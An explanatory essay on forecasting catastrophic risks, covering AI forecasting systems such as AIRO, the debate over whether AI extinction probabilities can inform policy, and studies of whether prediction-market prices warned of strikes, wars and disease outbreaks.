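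In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four models make forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of key sources. AIRO publishes each model's forecast and the unweighted median of all four. At launch, the models' estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%.

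A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people). The models estimate its probability from any cause and from AI specifically, over periods from six months to the end of the century. They also forecast "human disempowerment" by AI, and total harm from smaller events such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics.

Each of the smaller thresholds combines deaths, illness and economic damage. One, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could reach it. Harford thinks the smaller losses are useful because people can observe them and check the forecasts, and might learn something about larger risks from the results.

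AIRO also includes conditional questions. Each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risks if the score turns out higher or lower than expected. With the score set at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts, their estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. The best AI systems have probably matched superforecasters there, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The test's questions come from forecasting platforms and from data series, such as economic and conflict statistics, so the record is only indirect evidence of how well the models forecast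 a catastrophe with a chance below 1%.

A rise from one weekly update to the next could mean that the world has become more dangerous, that the models found different articles, or that a more pessimistic model has replaced one of the four. AIRO publishes each model's forecasts separately, so readers can at least check for the last of these.

### Could AI forecasters replace markets and panels?

The writer Scott Alexander thinks AI forecasters can do most of what people wanted from both. In his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. Hiring a superforecaster team for the same question would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. A rival system from Preseen put the chance at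 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. The agreement suggests that AI can reproduce a superforecaster's judgment for much less money, though it doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right.

Alexander also argues that questions to an AI forecaster need less careful wording than market contracts. Traders profit by exploiting gaps between a contract's written rule and what people think it means, so anyone who writes a contract has to guard against such gaps. An AI forecaster has no money at stake, and a user can explain what they want to know. The user can also ask about a small local risk that would never attract traders.

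AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander is too quick to assume that AI forecasting will keep improving at its recent pace. But AI doesn't have to surpass the best human forecasters to replace markets, since matching them would already save a lot of time and money.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, Alexander (2026) says AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions but have yet to prove themselves on several other kinds, including conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

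Forecasts of cause and effect are harder still, since a conditional forecast doesn't by itself show that one event causes another. An AI system can try to isolate the cause by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel to forecast but manageable for a machine. The Institute is testing such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the true effect, then compare that with the forecast. No one knows whether skill at Freeciv carries over to real policy.

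Alexander's third doubt is about forecasting AI itself. Leading forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) within the year, and it did. Some experts told Alexander that AI progress poses no special problem for forecasters. If it does, AIRO is directly affected, because its conditional questions start from the models' own forecasts of AI progress.

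### The reply from defenders of markets

Combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. Averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging four forecasts with unrelated errors would cut the typical error in half. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging four forecasts would cut it by only 8%, and averaging a thousand would cut it by about 11%. Nobody has published the correlation for AIRO, but it could well be high, because its four models come from two companies, were probably trained on much of the same text, and can search the same web. AIRO uses the median instead of the average, but if all four forecasts leave out the same danger, the median will too.

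Alexander, who still sees a role for markets, adds that a company or government might bias its models, or that the training data might bias them. This concern is greater for AIRO than for most forecasts because its models are estimating the danger of their own makers' products. There is no evidence that such bias has lowered AIRO's estimates, which are higher than those of LEAP's experts.

Defenders of markets also object that AI forecasters lose nothing when they are wrong. Human panelists may lose a prize or some standing, but a panel that takes the median gives a vague hunch as much weight as strong evidence, whereas a trader with strong evidence can bet more. Markets may also draw on unpublished knowledge, such as what a shipping clerk has noticed about insurance rates, while AIRO's models rely on their training and what they find online.

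Betting can test AI forecasters too. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder's system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Scott Alexander suggests trusting whichever AI wins money from the others, or using the market price, which would combine the views of many AI traders. Cheap AI labor could also create active markets on questions that people now ignore.

A market full of similar AI traders could repeat the mistakes they share, though. Someone who spotted a mistake could profit by betting against them, but only if the contract paid out soon enough to be worth the wait. Such bets could correct the odds of a strike expected this month, but they would do little to correct AIRO's 6% estimate for 2050.

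## The case against relying on these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the more basic objection that nobody has a sound method for producing estimates like AIRO's 6%. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity were getting far more attention from the public and policymakers, and argued that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

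They do not reject forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP, the expert panel on AI, and considers it extremely valuable. Both accept that trained forecasters do well on geopolitical events and can usefully predict AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on the economy. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they do not object to multiplying probabilities by losses for pandemics. A government that shares these views could follow the price of a contract on a war next month and still ignore the 6%.

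### Frequencies, theories and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Forecasters can count past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask the doubter to trust their judgment.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice of comparison cases matters more in geopolitics. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the eurozone. It had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any information about whether someone will build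 a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts, but AI has no equivalent theory. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. In AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

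Forecasters must then rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the probability estimates of a relatively worried AI expert and a relatively unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with everyone being equally clueless.

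Scott Alexander defends rough probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people have some relevant knowledge. They know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, so their estimate for AI should start low, but they also know that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. He says that giving the resulting estimate as a number is clearer than saying "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that a unique event can have a probability, but they object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of such an estimate.

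### Whether a track record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is enough reason to trust an extinction forecast that the forecaster can't explain. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections doesn't imply skill at predicting alien landings.

They add that ordinary scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never answers below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the log score to reliably rank the first forecaster ahead.

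This overstates the problem, because the two disagree on only 1% of those events and giving them different events adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand independent questions would be enough. That is still a lot, and none of them could be about extinction.

Smaller harms, such as the losses AIRO forecasts, could supply many of the questions. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the risk of global catastrophes, similarly proposes checking any probabilities a method gives for smaller, more common disasters against what happens. This works well for asteroids because the same physics covers large and small ones. It is less convincing for AI because a forecaster could be excellent at predicting losses from cyberattacks and have no idea whether people could control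 a superintelligent system. Still, doing badly on the small harms would be a reason to discount a forecaster's views on the large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A similar bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. That rule may be fair for deciding when to legislate, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

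### Reasons a government can give

If a government bans companies from releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download, it harms people who would have used them, and they are entitled to ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many of those harmed by the ban would not be satisfied to hear that a panel's median estimate was 3%. The 2022 tournament published its forecasters' reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found it mostly speculative. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

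The main reply is that a government which refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Take a hypothetical rule that would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the rule pays for itself when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p \times \$1{,}000\text{ billion} > \$10\text{ billion},$$

that is, when *p* is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is behaving as if the chance were below 2%. Because it never wrote the figure down, nobody can challenge it.

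A reader made a related point in a comment on the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development. Their prediction that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

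This reply does not show that the published estimates are reliable. The government in the example only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 2%, and it may have other grounds for rejecting the rule, such as fairness. Writing down a bad guess also doesn't improve it. But a skeptic who says no estimate is good enough still hasn't told the government what to do about the rule.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a smaller decision of this kind when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he admits that he doesn't know how worried to be, but reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The 0.1% is an illustration, and the real effect could be a thousand times smaller, but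 saving about 8,000 lives would still make sitting on a panel worthwhile.

The same arithmetic is more dangerous when the action is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development. An error of a factor of a thousand could reverse the decision to halt AI development, though it would hardly matter to Gowers's choice.

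Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a single probability. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, for example, is low partly because people would try to deflect any large asteroid they found heading for Earth. A government that saw the low number and canceled its deflection program would raise the risk. Forecasts of the risk with and without a given policy would be more useful, but AI forecasters have not yet proved that they can make such conditional forecasts well.

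### When the reasoning behind a tiny number is wrong

Some forecasts of catastrophe do come with a detailed argument. Ord and colleagues show why even these can mislead when the stated risk is very small. Scientists who calculate a risk have really calculated it on the assumption that their reasoning is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for sound reasoning. The full probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

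Suppose the scientists arrive at a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. Then

$$P(X)=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 0.99+\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 0.01\approx\frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Ten of those eleven parts per million come from the possible flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. A second, independent argument would help far more. If it also gave one in a million and had the same 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total would drop to about 1.1 in a million.

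A 1% chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get. They also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York state that some people feared might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

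The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was even more reassuring than the original figure.

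A flaw in an estimate could mean the risk is either higher or lower than stated, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws therefore matters for an estimate of one in a million and hardly at all for a forecast like AIRO's 6%. Skeptics who argue that AI almost certainly can't cause extinction should also allow for a mistake in their argument.

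Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the safety argument fails came from. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is in that case, and most of the final estimate depends on that number. The calculation gives good reason to distrust "one in a million" but much weaker reason to replace it with 11 in a million.

### Ignorance behind a single number

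In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. He gives the example of a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, including the three unseen ones, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Belief and Plausibility are equal when there is no ignorance.

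An expert who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 25% might mean that the evidence supports exactly that, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. Another might have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, and still give 25% when asked for one number. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

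Alexander would answer that a probability isn't meant to convey how much someone knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads, and anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is can ask. Lohn wants policymakers to ask, but they often don't. However, Lohn's method may not help them choose. A government deciding on the $10 billion rule needs to know whether the chance is above 2%, and a range from 0.1% to 99.7% includes values on both sides of that threshold.

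### Small numbers and missing questions

Even a good forecast can fail as a warning if people take "3%" to mean "no". Narayanan and Kapoor write that, without a lot of practice, people tend to put small numbers into a category like "insignificantly small". Even 15% can sound reassuring. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave that as the chance of AI doom and called it techno-optimistic. Restating the number over a longer period can help, since a 3% chance each year adds up to about 26% over ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the numbers and have experts state their fears plainly, but people can dismiss "unlikely" at least as easily as "3%".

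A large projected death toll doesn't guarantee action either. In 2019, a report by a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost a dollar or two per person per year in most countries. Governments did not prepare adequately before COVID. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their follow-up essay that governments funded only a fraction of the need afterward, and they blame voters for rewarding spending on relief more than on preparation.

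Prediction markets also fail when nobody asks about a danger. It gets no probability, and a reader who sees a long list of low numbers may feel safer than they should. Question writers follow the news, so the topics they cover change over time. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and found that social questions rose from 12.6% of their earlier set to 28.2% of the later one, possibly because of COVID. They also expected to find fewer questions about Ukraine from before 2022.

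Zou and colleagues hoped AI could help, because forecasting relied on scarce human experts and so covered few questions. AI forecasters now make it practical to ask thousands of questions, but a person or an AI still has to think of the right ones.

The wording of a question can also leave out most of what matters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. A forecaster asked only about extinction could correctly give nuclear war almost no weight.

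Harford doubts that most people who exchange estimates of doom are trying to inform a decision. Some are making conversation, and others want attention or a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with methods inspired by Isaac Newton but advertised the forecasts that came true. Forecasts do help with decisions when data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather. For AI, Harford asks whether exchanging these estimates leads to serious conversations about regulation and defense or helps people avoid them.

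Harford also retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate even as customers bought laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes.

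## Do prices rise before wars and outbreaks?

Military strikes, ceasefires and epidemics happen often enough to test whether market prices rise before them, which is impossible for human extinction. Fan and colleagues ran the largest such test in October 2026, using all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket since November 2022. They studied only geopolitical events, and there is much less evidence on outbreaks.

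### Prices before 208 geopolitical events

To judge whether a price gave early warning of an event, researchers need to know when the public learned of it. Polymarket's resolutions come too late, since disputes can take days. Fan and colleagues instead dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the contract's written rule. An AI agent searched for that report twice, with a third search to settle disagreements. The team dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours.

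The researchers began with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept those that resolved Yes and could be settled by a single report. If one event settled several markets, they counted it once. They left out elections, official statements and anything scheduled in advance, which left 208 dated events. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, which happen on dates traders know in advance.

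For each event, the team tracked the most heavily traded contract that the event settled as Yes, and counted the event as correctly predicted if that contract traded at 50 cents or more. One day before the first report, 109 of the 193 events with an open contract (56%) passed this test, including all 51 central-bank decisions. The share of geopolitical events that passed rose to 64% six hours before the report and 78% one minute before, which means many prices moved only in the final hours.

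A week ahead, the figures were 43% for geopolitical events and 98% for central-bank decisions. The 43% leaves out the 76 events whose main contract had not opened yet. Counting those as missed would lower it to about 27%.

Prices were much higher before diplomatic events than before military strikes. The day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and other diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for both military strikes and ceasefires. This is to be expected, since governments usually announce meetings in advance, while an attacker tries to hide the date.

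Fan and colleagues found no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warnings, after allowing for the type of event and the deadline. Asterisk's analysis of a wider range of subjects found that markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. A subsidy could still help if it attracted better-informed traders than a popular topic does, but more money alone may not improve warnings of events a week away.

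The 50-cent test is also harsh. If a strike has a 30% chance of happening by a deadline, 30 cents is the right price, and the strike will sometimes happen. An airline deciding whether to fly over a country would want to know that the risk had risen from 2% to 32%. The 56% figure shows that anyone who waits for a price to pass 50 cents will miss many events, but it doesn't prove that the prices were wrong.

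### The strike on Iran

*Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (CJR, 2026) reports that people had bet half a billion dollars on when the US would strike Iran by the time it did so on February 28, 2026. A week before the strike, 25 contracts with different deadlines were still trading. Three of them are enough to show what traders expected.

| Deadline | Price on February 21 | Implied chance of a first strike since the previous deadline |
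|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 20 cents | 20% |
| March 31 | 63 cents | 43% |
| December 31 | 75 cents | 12% |
| No strike by December 31 | | 25% |

As with the contracts on Saddam Hussein's fall, the gaps between the prices show when traders expected the event. Traders put the chance of a strike at 20% by February 28 and 75% by the end of the year. Someone who saw only the February 28 price could have missed that they thought a strike was likely in 2026. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives about 27%, the chance that a strike would come by February 28 if it came in 2026.

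Traders had public reasons to expect a later date. The White House had given Iran a 15-day ultimatum on February 21, bne IntelliNews reported, and the two countries had talks scheduled in Geneva on February 26. On February 23, the contracts implied a 2% chance of a strike that day, 3% by the next day, 6% by February 25 and 9% by February 26. The strike came about a week before the ultimatum was due to expire.

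The February 28 contract had fallen to 7 cents by February 27, the day before the strike. *Prediction Markets Face Scrutiny Over Geopolitical Forecasting* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis that put the odds between 7% and 26% for most of that day, followed by a late surge of bets. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the contract, raising suspicions of a leak.

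Prices had earlier been wrong in the other direction. The contract on a strike by January 31 reached 78 cents on January 14, and it resolved No. Anyone who evacuated staff because of that price did so more than six weeks early. Such false alarms were fairly common. Fan and colleagues looked at 180 contracts that expired without an event in the 90 days before one happened, and 35 of them had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day.

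The February prices were still more informative than they look. On February 21, the February 28 contract cost 20 cents. It would have cost about 3 cents if traders had known only that a strike had a 75% chance by December 31 and had spread that chance evenly over the remaining 313 days. Even the later price of 7 cents was alarming with about two days left, because a 7% chance every two days would make a strike more likely than not within three weeks. A reader who doesn't consider the deadline will probably find 7% reassuring.

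### How much prices reveal about timing

Fan and colleagues separated the two parts of a forecast, whether an event happens and when, across all the ladders they could find. They identified 338 ladders containing 1,551 contracts. Of these, 282 had prices recent enough to read as a forecast, which gave 12,573 daily readings. Write *F*(*d*) for the chance that an event happens by deadline *d*. Then

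$$F(d)=\pi\,G(d),$$

where *π* is the price of the contract with the last deadline, and *G*(*d*) is the chance that the event happens by *d* if it happens by the last deadline at all. On February 21, *π* was 0.75 for Iran and *G* was 0.27 for February 28.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log score splits exactly into a part for whether and a part for when. Using base-2 logarithms, which measure information in bits, the three Iran contracts give

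$$-\log_2 0.20 \;=\; -\log_2 0.75 \;-\; \log_2 0.27 \;\approx\; 0.4+1.9 \;=\; 2.3.$$

Most of the penalty came from the date.

The team measured how much information prices added about whether an event would happen and when. To test the first, it compared prices with the base rate of similar events with similar deadlines. To test the second, it compared them with a forecast that spread the chance evenly over the remaining days. Prices improved on the base rate by an average of 0.25 bits per reading, but on the even spread by only 0.04 bits. Timing therefore made up about one eighth of the information prices added. The gain on timing is uncertain, and its true value could be zero.

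Almost all the information about timing came from days when traders gave the event at least a 50% chance. When they gave it less than 20%, the dates implied by the ladder were less accurate than a forecast that spread the probability evenly across the possible dates.

For each of 50 events, the team also took the ladder's predicted date to be the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more one day before the event. For 42 of them, the predicted date was a median of 18 days after the event. For the other eight, no deadline was priced that high.

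If some traders know more than others about when an event will happen, their purchases might help predict the date. Fan and colleagues estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts that regularly made or lost money on timing had real skill at it. They then tried to predict whether an event would happen within three days, first from current prices alone and then by adding each group's purchases over the previous 24 hours. The purchases did not improve the predictions. This would happen if prices quickly reflect what skilled traders know, but also if those traders had no idea of the date until the last few hours.

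### Reading a seven-day warning from the whole ladder

Most people who want to know whether an event will happen this week look at one contract, but its price covers the wrong period unless its deadline is exactly a week away. With a ladder of contracts that have different deadlines, they can estimate the chance for this week by assuming that the chance is the same on every day between two neighboring deadlines.

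On December 5, 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a Russian air or missile strike hitting an EU country at 37.4% by December 31 and 64% by the end of 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Odds of a Russian Strike on EU Hit 64%* (2026). The first deadline was 26 days away, and the implied chance of getting that far without a strike was 62.6%. The chance of a strike within seven days was therefore

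$$1-0.626^{\,7/26}\approx 12\%,$$

about a third of the displayed price.

A nearer deadline would make the estimate more precise. Let *S* be the chance that no strike has happened by a given day. For a day *s* between deadlines *a* and *b*,

$$S(s)=S(a)\left(\frac{S(b)}{S(a)}\right)^{\frac{s-a}{b-a}}.$$

Suppose there were also a contract for December 8, three days away, at 2 cents. Then *S* would be 0.98 after three days and 0.626 after 26, and the formula would put the seven-day risk at about 9%. This estimate is reliable only if the prices are. The Rio Times reports that traders exchanged only $5,600 on the 2027 contract in 24 hours, so a few orders could move its price.

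Fan and colleagues tested this method on their 12,573 daily readings. An event followed within seven days of 494 readings, or 3.9%. The number of separate events is smaller, because one event can follow several daily readings and settle more than one ladder. The team set the warning level for each method low enough to catch half of the 494 readings. At that level, 26.5% of the warnings from the whole ladder were right, compared with 21.1% of those from a single contract. A reader would therefore get about 930 warnings using the whole ladder, compared with about 1,170 using a single contract.

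A warning from the ladder therefore raised the chance of an event from about 4% to about 26%, which is useful, but three in four warnings were false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on how expensive or disruptive it is to act. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better than the simple formula.

The results change if only forecasts of 50% or more count as warnings. Fan and colleagues report the recall, precision and Brier scores of the two methods. The other figures in the table follow from the study's counts.

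| Seven-day forecast | Recall | Precision | Forecasts on the right side of 50% | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 43.5% | 24.1% | 92% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% | 96% | 0.033 |
| Always 0% | 0% | no warnings | 96% | 0.039 |

The price of a single contract, read as a seven-day forecast, had a worse Brier score than forecasting 0% every day. This is mostly due to misreading the price, which was never meant to cover only seven days. The whole ladder of contracts scored slightly better than always forecasting 0%.

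### Why 90% accuracy says little about warnings

The single contract in the table was on the correct side of 50% in 92% of cases, but it missed more than half of the events, and most of its warnings were false alarms. Polymarket's advertised accuracy of 90.4% a month ahead is calculated the same way, so its markets could still give poor warnings.

The figure comes from a dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) explains that McCullough removed extreme probabilities before calculating it, which keeps near-certain outcomes from inflating the number. But the data still included clearly unlikely outcomes, which McCullough said are part of the reason long-range markets score well, according to ForkLog's *Polymarket’s Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert*.

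In the Iran ladder, for example, 15 of the 25 open contracts were on the right side of 50 cents a week before the strike. Seven of those 15 had deadlines before February 28, and traders were right that nothing would happen by then. Of the 18 contracts that the strike settled as Yes, only eight were trading above 50 cents, a recall of 44%. Fan and colleagues want platforms to publish recall next to accuracy and to display the seven-day risk calculated from the whole ladder.

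Their own study also has weaknesses. The AI agent may have missed the earliest reports of some events, in which case part of the rise in the last six hours was a reaction to news. The 338 ladders come from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, so they amount to far fewer than 338 independent tests. The study covers only one platform. It also includes only events that somebody had thought to list, which probably makes the warnings look better than they were.

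### COVID, flu and hantavirus

Epidemics might be easier to anticipate than a secret attack, because they build up over weeks and leave traces in hospital data. Soon after it opened in July 2021, Kalshi began offering regular contracts on COVID cases and vaccinations. Asterisk describes them as exactly the kind of market that experts had advocated, but few people traded them. The contract on German cases that stood at 3% a week before Omicron resolved Yes. That alone proves little, since 3% events should happen now and then, but Asterisk reports several other big misses. It also found no hospital system or government agency that had used the prices.

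More recent contracts have not done much better. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) studied Polymarket's contracts on US flu hospitalizations and measles cases. The flu contracts asked which range the cumulative hospitalization rate would fall into. A cumulative rate can't go down, yet in the first market of the season, traders left 7.8% of the probability on ranges below the rate already reported. That share soon fell to about 1%, but it never reached zero. Betting against the impossible ranges would have made nearly risk-free money, but few people seem to have looked for such errors in markets where only $15,000 to $25,000 was traded in an average week.

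The flu prices were also less accurate than FluSight, a forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention builds from many research teams' models. Adding the market's prices to FluSight improved only one of three scores, and only slightly. For measles, a simple statistical model that used only past case counts beat the market in every month. The samples are small, with 16 flu markets and four months of measles contracts. Semafor's *Prediction markets may help disease tracking* relays a New Scientist report that markets often outperform epidemiological models. Dudley and Magdaleno's results suggest the opposite, at least for one platform and one season.

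All these contracts were about diseases that were already spreading. The hantavirus outbreak of 2026 came closer to testing whether markets can give early warning. A rare strain that can spread from person to person infected passengers on a cruise ship, and by early May three of the eight people with suspected infections had died. Mother Jones' *Polymarket’s Hot New Bet* (2026) reported that Polymarket users bet nearly $3 million in four days on whether there would be a hantavirus pandemic that year. An official at the World Health Organization (WHO) told reporters, "This is not the start of a Covid pandemic."

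When the outbreak became news, Polymarket traders put the chance that the WHO would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 at 19%. By June 1 it had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. A similar Kalshi contract on whether the WHO would declare an international emergency fell from 22.9% to 7%. Both prices were high just after the alarming news and dropped as the news faded. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage told Scientific American that such bets give some indication of how the public feels.

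Contracts that open after an outbreak can't warn of it, but Kalshi already had a contract on whether any new pandemic would begin in 2026. Its price was 17% after the cruise-ship cases became known, down from 19.7% a month earlier (Kalshi, 2026). So the price did not rise before or after the outbreak. But the contract was about a pandemic, not a small cluster of cases, and if the WHO's experts were right that the virus spreads poorly, traders were right not to push the price up.

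### Can markets detect a danger that nobody is watching?

Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk essay, sorted through about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and came to think that markets monitor risks but do not detect them. He removed markets on subjects such as sports and cryptocurrency prices, and used AI tools to sort the rest by possible use. That left 6,797 potentially useful markets, including the 2,821 that monitor risks. The median risk-monitoring market had $82,000 in trading. Schwarz thinks these markets are valuable to shipping companies and energy traders, who can follow a war through the prices quoted in the news.

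The finding about detection is based on less data. Schwarz has seen journalists cite prices in stories about known conflicts, but has never seen a news story that began with a prediction market. Schwarz's explanation, that only large stories attract enough traders, is plausible and fits the 76 events whose main contract opened in the last week, though it may also be that journalists don't look at prediction markets for stories.

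Fan and colleagues found that for 157 of 353 contracts, the price had reached near-certainty before the first report they could find, by a median of three hours. Defenders of markets could cite this as evidence that prices sometimes move before the news. But the AI agent used in the study may have missed earlier reports in those cases, and three hours is too short for most preparations anyway.

A better reply is that platforms open contracts too late for prices to rise before the event, because they list what bettors already want to bet on. Schwarz learned about COVID from Metaculus in February 2020 and avoided being stranded by canceling a trip. Metaculus members could forecast the epidemic without waiting for it to attract traders. Scott Alexander has suggested that real-money platforms let users write their own questions, as Manifold does.

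Contracts that open early with distant deadlines would also suit traders, who are better at predicting whether an event will happen than exactly when. One day before the events in Fan and colleagues' study, contracts that expired within a day after the event had a median price of 10 cents, while those that expired at least 90 days after it had a median price of 78 cents. A government that wants to stockpile medicine or move its citizens out of a country can often act without knowing the exact date.

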